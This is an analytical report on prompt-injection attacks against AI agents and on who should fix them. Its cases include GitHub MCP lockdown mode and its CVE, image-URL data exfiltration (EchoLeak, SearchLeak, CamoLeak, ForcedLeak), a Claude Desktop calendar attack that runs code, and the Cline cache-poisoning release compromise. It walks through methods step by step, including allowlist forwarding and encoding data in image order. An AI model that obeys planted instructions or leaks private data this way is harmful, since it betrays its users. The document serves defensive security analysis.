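According to the June 2026 documentation, lockdown mode is still off unless the user turns it on with a command-line flag or a setting sent to the remote server. A user who keeps the default settings gets the sanitisation but not the filter that could have stopped the Pacman issue.

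It's also unclear how much the filter covers. GitHub's documentation names the tools for reading a single issue, a single pull request, and their comments and reviews. It doesn't name the tools for listing issues, searching pull requests, viewing a pull request's changes, or reading files. The file-reading tool can fetch files from a pull request that nobody has accepted yet, so a stranger could have written them. The server may filter some of this content anyway, since GitHub also describes lockdown mode in general terms as covering public content. The gap matters because Invariant's attack began with the agent going through a list of issues.

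Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a different limit, which a developer found in an August 2026 test. With lockdown mode on, the developer tried to read two issues in the tool server's own public repository. The server refused to show an outsider's issue, as expected, but it also refused to show one by someone the developer believed had push access. The error messages indicated that the developer's token lacked permission to look up either issue author's rights. The developer guessed that lockdown mode was meant for people protecting their own repositories and concluded that it was unsuitable for reading other people's. Refusing when in doubt is safer, but users who keep getting errors have an obvious reason to turn the feature off.

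### Controlling where private data may go

Lockdown mode keeps untrusted text away from the agent, but it doesn't stop private data from leaving if a planted instruction gets through. A fuller remedy would also have to track where data came from and where the agent may send it.

GitHub has built part of this for another product, Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically on repositories. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes the method, an established security technique called decentralised information flow control. Every piece of data and every agent carries two sets of labels. Secrecy labels record which private source the data came from, and integrity labels record how far the system trusts it. If S is a set of secrecy labels, the secrecy rules are:

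- Reading: S(resource) ⊆ S(agent). An agent may read data only if it already has all of the data's secrecy labels.
- Writing: S(agent) ⊆ S(resource). An agent may write only to places that have all of the agent's secrecy labels.

If an agent may read a private repository p, then S(agent) = {p}. A public repository has no secrecy labels, and {p} is not a subset of the empty set, so the system would refuse the write and the Pacman pull request would never appear. The agent could still read public issues while working on private code, which Invariant's rule forbids. But an agent cleared to read private code could never write to a public repository, even if it hadn't opened any private files.

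So far, Agentic Workflows filters content only by how trusted it is. In public repositories, the default filter allows only content that is already merged or comes from owners, members, collaborators and certain other approved sources, according to GitHub's documentation. Private repositories have no default filter. GitHub Next wrote that the system tracks data from private repositories but doesn't yet stop it from reaching places it shouldn't, so integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos", which is the kind of leak Invariant demonstrated.

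This is decent support for Invariant's view that the full remedy belongs in the agent system. GitHub can do the checking in Agentic Workflows because it supplies the software around the agent there, whereas with Claude Desktop it supplies only the tools. According to the June 2026 documentation, the tool server's code now includes a component for attaching information-flow labels to tool outputs. These labels could help another company's application decide what to allow, but that company would have to enforce them.

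### The flaws in lockdown mode

Aikido, a security company, lists a flaw in how lockdown mode checked permissions before version 1.0.3 of the server, which it says fixed the problem. The server could misjudge whether an author had push access or whether a repository was private, which Aikido says allowed malicious users to get past the filter. Aikido rates the risk as high and labels the flaw "Pre-CVE", meaning it found the problem before any public disclosure or CVE. Only Aikido claims that attackers could get past the filter. Its list of affected versions is also doubtful, because it starts at 0.0.1, and the server had already reached 0.4.0 when DevClass wrote about it, months before GitHub announced lockdown mode.

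Another flaw is much better documented. NIST's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), an entry published on 26 June in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw as affecting versions from 0.22.0 until it was fixed in 1.1.2. GitHub was the source of the entry.

The bug affected servers that several people share over the web. To check whether an author is trusted, the server queries GitHub about the repository and the author's permissions, using a user's credentials. The server kept the credentials of the first person to connect and used them to check everybody's requests until someone restarted it, when it should have used the credentials of whoever was making each request.

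GitHub's advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*, describes what could go wrong. Two people may have different views of the same repository, so an answer that was right for the first user could be wrong for the next, and a stranger's text could reach the model as trusted. The server also compares an author's name with the current user's, but the bug made it use the first user's name instead. If a match counts as safe, as the code suggests, the first user's comments could have passed the filter for everyone else. If the first user's token expired, every later check failed.

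The advisory demonstrates the cause with a short program in which two users receive the same stored object, but it doesn't show anyone stealing data. Docker's page lists no known exploit and rates the bug's severity 6, or medium. An attacker would still have needed a planted instruction that worked on the model and an agent with access to something worth stealing. The bug mattered most to organisations relying on lockdown mode.

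By Invariant's own account, the server's code had no defect in May 2025 that a CVE could describe. GitHub then promised that, with lockdown mode on, the server would withhold text written by people without push access, so a failure to do so became an ordinary software bug. The record for CVE-2026-48529 classifies it as improper access control, a type of fault that long predates the use of language models with GitHub. The bug has an owner, a range of affected versions and a definite fix. This helps customers, who can check their version number instead of debating the architecture.

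The benefit is limited to what GitHub promised. A customer can install version 1.1.2, leave lockdown mode off and give an agent a token for all their repositories. The agent can then read an issue that a stranger wrote in plain English, open a private file and publish what it finds, and none of this would count as a recurrence of CVE-2026-48529.

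## The view that the product displaying the answer must close the leak, and the image cases

GitHub's lockdown mode limits what an agent can read. Others would rather control the last step, when an application puts the model's answer on the user's screen. If the answer includes an image from an outside website, fetching the image can hand private data to whoever runs the website. The application's owner decides whether to fetch the image or leave it out, no matter what the model wrote or who tricked it into writing it. On this view, the owner can therefore stop the leak and should do so.

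Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* says a chat product is vulnerable if it has access to both private data and untrusted text and also displays images from any address the model writes. In June 2026, he added that the route by which data leaves is "by far the easiest leg to restrict" of the lethal trifecta if the product is to stay useful. This is plausible, because hiding strangers' bug reports from a GitHub agent, or private messages from Slack AI, would make either much less useful, while few users would notice if their assistant stopped loading pictures from unfamiliar websites.

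### How an image address carries data

Chat assistants usually write in Markdown, which formats text with punctuation marks. A model can include an image by writing a caption and a web address in the right brackets. When the application displays the image, the user's browser contacts that address to fetch it.

An address can hold more than the name of a picture. Websites often put extra information after a question mark, such as the size of picture they want. Suppose the model writes an image with this address, in which "picture-server" stands for some outside website:

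`picture-server/logo.png?note=BLUE-TEAPOT`

The browser sends the whole address to picture-server, and the owner of that server can read BLUE-TEAPOT in its log. In an attack, the planted instruction has the model replace BLUE-TEAPOT with a password or a summary of the conversation. The server can send back a transparent picture one pixel wide, so the user sees nothing unusual.

The malicious link in Slack AI worked only if the user clicked it, but browsers load images automatically. In *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes an early demonstration. Microsoft's assistant could discuss the web page a user had open, so Rehberger planted an instruction in the text of a page. A reader's comment or an advertisement could have carried the same instruction. Bing Chat immediately printed a message that the injection had succeeded. Two turns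 later, it displayed an image whose address contained an encoded summary of the page and the chat, including a secret from further down the page.

### What the owners did in 2023 and 2024

Many products had this flaw in the first two years. Willison listed Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM among the earlier examples. The owners of the six products below chose various remedies.

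| Product and owner | When the owner acted | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, Microsoft | 15 June 2023, after a report on 8 April | An allowlist of Microsoft's own image addresses |
| Claude, Anthropic | 26 July 2023, after a report on 12 July | No image until the user clicks "Show Image" |
| Azure AI Playground, Microsoft | 13 September 2023, after a report on 24 July | No images from Markdown |
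| ChatGPT, OpenAI | December 2023, after a report in early April | A safety check on each image address, in the web version only |
| GitHub Copilot Chat, GitHub | 2024 | No images from untrusted addresses |
| Google AI Studio, Google | August 2024, within 24 hours of a public appeal | Image code displayed as plain text |

Displaying no images at all is the most thorough of these. According to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*, Microsoft seems to have done this in the Playground, a site for trying out models, by inserting a space that broke the image code. Rehberger considered that flaw less serious than the others because the Playground couldn't yet fetch outside content, so the user had to paste in the attacker's text.

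Bing Chat could generate images on request, so Microsoft couldn't simply turn images off. It introduced a content security policy, in which a website tells the browser which addresses it may load content from. The browser enforces this list whatever the model does. Rehberger found four Bing addresses on Microsoft's list, and his earlier attacks no longer worked.

Anthropic let the user decide whether to load the image. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* describes a test in which Rehberger hid an instruction in the middle of a short biography of Einstein and uploaded the file to Claude. After the fix, Claude showed a button instead of the image. Rehberger called this imperfect, and a user who trusts Claude has little reason not to press the button, but the data no longer leaves without any action by the user.

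OpenAI took the longest, and it initially gave the report the status "won't fix". The posts that mention this don't give its reasons. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a change in December 2023, a day after Rehberger had stolen a consenting volunteer's conversation in a live demonstration. The web version of ChatGPT began sending each image address to an OpenAI server, which decided whether it was safe. The iPhone app had no such check. OpenAI didn't publish the criteria, and Rehberger couldn't work out why an address ending in "a.png" passed and one ending in "d.png" failed. Of 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit, nine passed, which was enough to send out the word "hi" using one image per letter.

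Willison (2023) called the check "half-baked" and wondered why OpenAI didn't just block images from outside addresses. Outsiders can inspect an allowlist, whereas a secret check leaves customers to trust the company or keep testing, as Rehberger did.

A leak in Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Google's models, suggests that the repair itself can be quick. In Embrace The Red's *Google AI Studio*, an employee uploads a batch of performance reviews, one of which contains a planted instruction. The model then displays an invisible image for each review, with a summary of the review in the image's address. Rehberger had reported a similar leak in the product before and wasn't sure whether this one was new or had been there all along. Google's official channel gave him no date for a fix, so he tagged a Google executive, Logan Kilpatrick, on X. Google fixed the leak within 24 hours.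 Researchers without a public following presumably can't count on such a fast response.

### GitLab Duo, where one company owned nearly everything

The view is most convincing when the same company owns both the assistant and the source of the text it reads. GitLab, for example, runs a site where programmers keep their code, with a built-in assistant called Duo. The model is Anthropic's Claude, and GitLab controls the rest.

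Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* describes an attack that the firm reported on 12 February 2025. Its researchers planted instructions in comments, bug reports, source code and proposed changes, and Duo followed them in every place they tried. They could also hide the text from people, such as by making it white. In the full demonstration, they hid an instruction in a proposed change to a public project. When a user asked Duo an ordinary question about the file, Duo fetched code from a private project that the user could access and put it in an image address. The user's browser then sent the code to the researchers' server.

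To make Duo's answers safe to display, GitLab passed them through DOMPurify, a widely used program that strips dangerous code from web content, but DOMPurify doesn't remove ordinary images by default. Duo also displayed its answers line by line as they arrived, so the browser could load an image before GitLab's software had the whole answer and could determine how to handle it.

GitLab's patch stops Duo from displaying images and forms that point to addresses outside GitLab's own domain. Legit Security said the attack no longer worked. GitLab also accepted that both the display fault and the prompt injection were security issues. Slack's first reply conceded much less. It helped that GitLab could make the fix alone, without Anthropic retraining Claude or customers changing their permissions.

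The patch does not cover everything in Legit Security's report. The firm had also got Duo to recommend a malicious software package and to describe a harmful change as safe, and neither attack needs an image. GitLab told the firm that it had remedied the prompt injection too, but Legit Security explains only the change to the display. Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* concluded that GitLab had fixed the rendering bug but that "the risk remains".

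### Trusted addresses that forward the request

An allowlist works only if the servers on it keep what they receive to themselves. Many don't, for respectable reasons. A chat service may fetch a web page to show a preview of it, and a search engine may fetch a picture to find others like it. Both accept the address of another server as part of the request. In the earlier example, an attacker could have the model write an image address like this:

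`trusted-server/preview?target=picture-server/BLUE-TEAPOT`

The browser finds trusted-server on the list and contacts it. Trusted-server then contacts picture-server and passes on BLUE-TEAPOT. The content security policy governs only what the browser loads, so it doesn't affect the second request.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's email, files and chats, leaked data this way in 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how his team at the security firm Aim got past several defences, starting with a single email from outside the company:

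1. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let the email through. The researchers had written it as if it were addressed to a human reader, and it never mentioned AI.
2. Copilot retrieved the email when the user asked about any of several workplace topics, because the researchers had made it long and given it a heading for each topic.
3. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4, followed the instruction to put the most sensitive information it could see into an image address.
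4. Microsoft's software removed outside links and images from answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them in Markdown.
5. The allowlist prevented the browser from contacting the researchers' server directly, so they sent the request through a Microsoft Teams address that was on the list and would forward it.

The researchers had first found a forwarding service in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files, but it required the victim to accept an invitation, which the Teams route did not. The researchers also got Copilot to leave the email out of its citations, which would have made the leak hard to trace.

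Aim called EchoLeak the first "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. The victim doesn't have to open the email or click anything but, according to Ravia, must ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. This requirement offers little protection because people use Copilot to ask questions.

Microsoft owned the assistant, the allowlist and the Teams service, so no other company had to act, but the fix still took five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim found the flaw in January, and that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, attributed the delay partly to the time it took to find the right teams inside Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

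Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time Aim published in June. It thanked Aim and said that "no customer action is required" and that the report had come before any customers were harmed. Aim knew of no victims either.

Aim's pages differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia wrote that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations could label sensitive data or configure Copilot to ignore outside emails. If so, some customers could have reduced the risk, but only by knowing about it in advance and giving up a useful part of the product.

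### The same weakness a year later

In *SearchLeak* (June 2026), the security firm Varonis described another leak from the enterprise version of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack started with a link to Copilot's search page. Anyone can put a search query in such a link, and Copilot treated the query as an instruction. The attacker therefore didn't have to plant text in the victim's mailbox. The victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft website, which ordinary phishing filters would be unlikely to block.

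Copilot then searched the victim's email and wrote an image address containing the title of a message. Microsoft's software was supposed to turn such code into harmless text, but it did this only once the answer was complete, and the browser had already loaded the image while the answer was arriving. Legit Security had described much the same timing fault in GitLab Duo nearly 13 months earlier.

The image request went to Bing, which was on the allowlist. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches the picture for analysis, so Bing's servers delivered the stolen title to the attacker. The allowlist that Ravia printed in 2025 already covered every address under Bing's domain. Microsoft had obvious reasons to trust its own search engine, but after EchoLeak it also had reason to check which listed services would forward a request. Varonis now advises security teams to make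 that check.

The instruction Varonis published steals the title of one email, which can be valuable when the email contains a login code. Varonis also lists salary files and acquisition plans among the things attackers could steal. That is a reasonable inference from what Copilot could search, but it goes beyond the published example.

Microsoft patched the flaw. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that the company assigned it the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June and rated it critical. According to WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026), there was no public evidence of active exploitation when Varonis published.

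### An allowlist that the attacker never had to break

GitHub's website lets the browser load images only from GitHub's own addresses. A relay called Camo fetches outside images for display in documents, but only from addresses GitHub has signed beforehand. A model that makes up a new address containing stolen text can't produce the signature, so Camo refuses the request.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how one of the firm's researchers got around this in June 2025. He had GitHub sign a separate image address for each letter and symbol, then put the whole set in an instruction hidden in a pull request. When another user asked Copilot Chat about the pull request, Copilot read that user's private material and displayed the signed images in an order that spelled it out. Every address was valid and contained nothing secret. The researcher recovered the text from the order in which the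 requests reached his server.

This works because a model that can choose among n approved addresses can convey up to log₂ n bits of information with each image it displays. With 64 addresses, that is 6 bits, about enough for one character. Rehberger had exploited this on a smaller scale when he got "hi" past ChatGPT's safety check. A check that looks at one address at a time can't catch the leak, because the secret is in the sequence of addresses. Rehberger had suggested limiting the number of images in an answer, which would at least reduce how much leaks.

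In the demonstration, Copilot leaked the description of an unannounced security flaw from a private project. GitHub told Legit Security that it had fixed the problem by 14 August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat entirely. This is stricter than what GitHub did the year before for Copilot Chat in the code editor VS Code, where it blocked untrusted addresses. It also leaves the least room for error, because nobody has to judge which addresses are safe.

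### A trusted address that changed hands

An address can also stop being trustworthy when someone else buys it. Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies build agents that work with their customer records. In 2025, the security firm Noma found that Salesforce's allowlist still included a domain whose registration had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reported that anyone could buy the domain for as little as $5.

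Noma's attack, which it called ForcedLeak, began with Web-to-Lead, a form on a company's website where potential customers leave their details. Noma put an instruction in the description field, which entered the customer database as part of an ordinary enquiry. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent also followed the planted instruction. It looked up email addresses of other potential customers and put them in the address of an image on the expired domain, which Noma's researchers had bought. Willison noted that the researchers received the data in their server logs.

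The allowlist was the last obstacle, and Noma said the theft "would have been impossible" without a way around it, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. This is good evidence that the display's owner can stop a leak. The case also shows that the owner has to maintain the list, because an entry that was safe when added can become dangerous even if the product doesn't change.

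Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July 2025, three days after receiving it. On 8 September it began enforcing a new allowlist, Trusted URLs, which prevents agents from sending output to unlisted addresses. It also took back the expired domain and corrected its content security policy. The dates come from *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team.

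Salesforce described the list in its alert to customers as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The company was planning for more injections to succeed and trying to stop data from getting out when they did. Its subsidiary Slack had been much less direct a year earlier.

Gruss had named Agentforce in June 2025 as a product that might have a flaw like EchoLeak, about seven weeks before Noma reported one. Aim had delayed publication until Microsoft finished its repair, hoping that other vendors would then check their own products. The expired domain was Salesforce's own mistake, but the general method was already public when Noma reported the flaw.

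### When the owner declines

Even when one company clearly owns the leaking product, it may not fix the leak. In October 2025, the security firm Checkmarx reported an image leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, in which a planted instruction sent an API key from a developer's working environment to an outside server. Microsoft decided on 4 November that the leak was not a security vulnerability. In a reply printed in Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, Microsoft said that the attack needed several unusual actions by the user, didn't work reliably in different environments, and triggered warnings. It also assumed that users review and trust the code they choose to run.

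Some of this may be fair, since a leak that works only after a user has dismissed a warning is less serious than EchoLeak. Checkmarx had a video of the attack working but acknowledged that getting an agent to read the malicious page could be complicated. The last assumption is harder to accept, because Checkmarx's planted text could be in something like an online article, and a developer who trusts their own code hasn't agreed to trust every article their assistant reads.

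The image cases don't support Checkmarx's further claim that vendors generally treat this kind of behaviour as a risk that users accept. Microsoft itself fixed EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and Anthropic, GitHub, GitLab, Google and Salesforce all changed their products. OpenAI eventually reversed its "won't fix" decision.

Google's Gemini assistant already blocked outside images, so Checkmarx tried a clickable link with the secret in its address, the same method PromptArmor used against Slack AI. Google closed the report after four days with the status "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", but wrote in its letter that the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Both reasons could be true, but a customer deciding whether to rely on Gemini would want to know which one led Google to close the report.

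Links are harder to restrict than images. People use assistants to find web pages, so an assistant that removed every outside link would serve them poorly. Google removes links that its Safe Browsing service knows to be malicious, but Checkmarx pointed out that an attacker can register a new domain that isn't listed yet. Willison's point that the leak is easy to close is therefore strong for images but considerably weaker for links.

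### Other ways out

Reddy and Gujral (2025) studied the Microsoft case in *EchoLeak* and recommended strict content security policies, along with other measures such as separating trusted from untrusted text in the prompt and controlling access according to where data came from. Gruss likewise thought the long-term fix was to redesign the model or the application around it. Under both recommendations, the display is one layer of defence, which seems right because an agent can send data out without displaying anything.

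Blocking every image on the screen would have made no difference in two reported cases. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* reported that data could leave through the closed-off environment where ChatGPT runs code. Varonis had also found a leak, called Reprompt, in Microsoft's consumer version of Copilot. It involved no image, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*. Copilot made the outside requests itself, and its safeguard checked only the first one.

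OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional mode that closes several routes for data theft at once by limiting or turning off live web access, images in answers and other connected features. OpenAI introduced it for business customers in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. Willison approved of the mode because it relies on fixed rules that an attacker can't override by manipulating the model, but he noted that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined data theft. By November 2026, OpenAI had patched a flaw that let researchers bypass the mode, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

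Lockdown Mode removes much of what makes an agent useful, so blocking every route by which data could leak is not a minor sacrifice like blocking images. It also leaves the model as vulnerable to injection as before. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* pointed out that the mode can't stop injections from happening, and a compromised model can still give the user false information or bad advice.

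Ownership is clear in the image cases largely because one company ran both the assistant and the product that displayed its answers. It is less clear when an agent's text ends up in another company's product. A developer may build an agent that returns plain text and loads no images, and a customer may then connect it to a ticketing system or chat service that does load them. The trackr.live commentary warns that such products can fetch an address automatically even if the agent's own software never would. The ticketing company may not know that a model wrote the text, and the agent's developer can't change how the ticketing system displays it. The customer who connected the two may be the only one who knows that private data can now get out.

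## The view that whoever configured the agent is responsible

If only the customer knows what an agent is connected to, one could easily conclude that the customer is responsible for what the agent does. Anthropic took roughly this position in February 2026, after security researchers showed that a calendar entry could make its Claude Desktop application run an attacker's code. Eight days after the researchers published their findings, someone used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent. Cline's developers had let any GitHub user send text to an agent that could run commands, and they largely accepted the blame.

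### The case for holding customers to their settings

People want agents that can act, so vendors have to offer abilities that are dangerous in some settings. A programmer may reasonably let an agent run any command on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it, but not on a laptop full of payroll files. The vendor can't see which machine the agent is running on, whether strangers can add events to the customer's calendar, or what other tools the customer has installed. If the vendor blocked every dangerous combination, it would also block some that customers need and have made safe.

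Vendors also design agents to ask for permission. Anthropic tells users that its coding agent, Claude Code, requires approval before running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), "giving you direct control". Someone who turns approvals off has chosen to give up that control. Similarly, an ordinary program can usually do whatever the person who installed it can do, and few people blame the maker of the operating system when someone runs a script without reading it.

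Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to MCP itself. The company called a way of running commands through MCP software "expected" and declined to patch the protocol, according to *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* in Tom's Hardware.

### A calendar entry and a tool that runs commands

The calendar attack appears in LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published on 9 February 2026. Claude Desktop extensions are tool servers users can install with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. They run with the full rights of the user's account. One extension, Desktop Commander, can run commands on the computer.

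LayerX, a browser security firm, created a Google Calendar event called "Task Management". Its description contained plain instructions to download code from a GitHub repository and run it. The researchers then asked Claude to check their latest events and "take care of it for me". Claude read the event and had Desktop Commander carry out the instructions. An attacker could have read files, copied passwords or changed the system's settings in the same way.

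LayerX called this a "zero-click" attack and gave it 10 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. As with EchoLeak, the user still has to ask a question, and in this case it must be vague enough for Claude to treat the event as a task. LayerX reported no real victims. It said more than 10,000 users were exposed but didn't say how many of them had connected both a calendar and a tool that runs commands.

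Anthropic declined to fix the flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company told LayerX that the attack "falls outside our current threat model", because users choose which tool servers to run and grant them permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the victim has installed the tools on purpose and allowed them to run without permission prompts. The company recommended using the same caution with these tools as with any third-party software.

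LayerX and Anthropic disagree about whether the user sees a confirmation prompt. LayerX wrote that the attack needs "no confirmation prompt" but didn't describe the approval settings it used. Anthropic's account is more likely to be right because, as in the GitHub case, Claude Desktop asks before each tool call unless the user has chosen "Always Allow". The security vendor Geordie AI pointed out that Claude Desktop can't run code when first installed, and that the user has to enable both the calendar and the tool that runs commands.

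This makes Anthropic's defence fairly strong. The default was cautious, and with approvals on, the user would have seen a request to download and run unfamiliar code just after asking about meetings. That is a much clearer warning than most approval prompts give.

The comparison with third-party software is weaker. Caution when installing a program protects people from dishonest or careless programmers, but Desktop Commander did what its makers had promised. A user could have investigated it thoroughly and still been exposed, because the danger was that a stranger could decide which commands it ran. Someone who lets a tool run commands without asking probably means commands that serve their own requests. Neither LayerX nor Anthropic mentions a setting that would let Desktop Commander act freely on the user's requests but ask before acting on text from a calendar. LayerX wanted a similar safeguard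 that would require explicit consent before calendar data could reach a tool that runs code.

Anthropic also influenced what users installed. Geordie AI noted in a separate advisory that one-click installation makes it easy to accumulate extensions without a security review, and that people may assume a marketplace has vetted what it distributes. Because Anthropic supplied the application, the model and the marketplace, it was better placed than most vendors to notice that a popular combination was dangerous.

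Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* compared the attack with Miggo's calendar attack on Gemini, made public a month earlier. Google fixed the Gemini flaw. Google had built the features that Miggo's attack used, whereas the Claude user had added the dangerous tool. This explains the two companies' replies better than any difference in how they view prompt injection.

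Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI needs a "shared responsibility" model, which would define who secures each layer. Cloud-computing companies have long used such models with their customers. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) described a similar debate over whether vendors must ship secure products or corporate security chiefs must adjust the settings.

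A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, suggests that responsibility doesn't always fall on one party. Constantin reported in July 2026 that another extension could forge a mouse click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, because Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click was real. The security firm Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking". Turning on that setting made the attack worse, but Anthropic was responsible for the missing check.

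### How an issue title could reach Cline's release system

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an automated job on GitHub to sort incoming bug reports. It used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's software for running Claude on GitHub. The developers let anyone with a GitHub account start the job by opening an issue, and gave Claude eight tools, including a shell and web access.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. Writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, he described how an attacker could get from an issue to Cline's published software:

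1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message and tells Claude to install a helper package.
2. Claude installs the package, and a script inside it runs the attacker's code on the machine doing the job.
3. The code fills the repository's cache, where GitHub keeps files to speed up later jobs, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes the older entries to make room, and the attacker replaces them with altered copies.
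4. Cline's nightly release job loads the altered files, and the attacker's code copies the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

The nightly credentials could also publish Cline's ordinary releases, which reach far more people.

Khan tried the planted title on a copy of the repository and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 ran his code in every attempt, though he didn't say how many attempts he made. That model had the lowest attack success rate in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported. But installing a package is normal for a coding agent, and Claude had no chance to inspect the script before it ran.

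Cline had taken some precautions. In *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) explained that the job could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't change the code. It also had no access to the publishing credentials, which, as Willison noted, limited the damage a prompt injection could do directly. But an attacker could bypass these limits through the cache, because GitHub lets any job on a repository's main branch use the same cache, even a job that wasn't designed to use one. In November 2025, GitHub had also begun deleting old entries as soon as the cache passed 10 GB, rather than once every 24 hours. Khan wrote that this made the attack much easier.

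These details count against the claim that only the customer knows what is connected to what. Cline's developers evidently didn't realise that their bug-sorting job was connected to their release job. GitHub had built the connection, which Khan described as often misunderstood.

### The unanswered report and the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He followed up with a Cline developer on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February. He received only what looked like an automatic reply with a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. By Rizwan's account, Cline removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

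Someone at Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages, so the exposed one stayed active. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous message from someone who claimed to have working credentials for Cline, and he forwarded it. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked all the old credentials. On 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program.

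The release differed from the previous version only by an added line that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, put the downloads at about 4,000 before Cline withdrew the release roughly eight hours later. Automated systems may have made some of those downloads. Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, had flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, partly because it lacked the usual cryptographic proof of where it came from.

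Rizwan called the addition benign and wrote that no one had accessed or stolen users' data. Likhith, whose company sells tools for catching bad releases, called OpenClaw an exceptionally valuable implant because it can read files, run commands and keep running in the background. He also cited a critical flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but it probably didn't apply because the added line installed the latest version. No source reports a theft from anyone who installed the release. Still, the incident was more than a demonstration, because people received software they hadn't asked for.

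The intruder certainly used a stolen npm token, and very likely got it through prompt injection. Khan found failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that showed signs of Cacheract, his publicly available cache-tampering tool. He wrote that the bug-sorting job was the most obvious way in, but that it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. A later investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the intruder came across Khan's test before he published and used the bug-sorting job to steal the credentials. Rizwan blames the same weakness but doesn't identify the malicious issue. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the intruder's identity and aims were unclear.

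If the theft did happen when the jobs failed, it came about a month after Khan's first report, and Cline could have prevented it by reading its security mail. Cline told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable", and later that he had been right to suspect it hadn't replaced every credential.

Cline removed the bug-sorting jobs and said any future ones would have no shell access. Its release jobs no longer use the cache. It replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular job and version of the code. Staff must now test that an old credential has stopped working instead of relying on a management page. Rizwan wrote that giving a model a shell while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". When he wrote, Cline was still working on a formal process for handling security reports.

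### What Anthropic had told its customers

Anthropic had warned about the setting that Cline used. Anthropic's documentation page *Security*, revised on 20 November 2025, a month before Cline created the job, says that by default only people who can change a repository may trigger Claude Code Action. The page labels the option to let others trigger it "RISKY" and restricts that option to jobs with "extremely limited permissions", such as labelling issues. It also warns that outside contributors may hide instructions in what they write.

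Cline therefore had a safe default, a narrower setting and a written warning. It could have limited the job to trusted users, or kept it open to everyone and removed the agent's shell access. On these facts, the view that whoever configured the agent is responsible seems right, and Cline didn't argue otherwise.

But Anthropic's official example for sorting issues also used the risky setting. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) found that the example let any GitHub user trigger the agent, with a comment explaining that this was "required" if outsiders were to open issues. Many repositories had copied the example with this setting, and Anthropic used the same setting in its own. Cline's job was riskier in one respect, because it gave Claude a general-purpose shell, whereas the example ran a labelling command. Neither Rizwan nor Khan says whether Cline started from the example.

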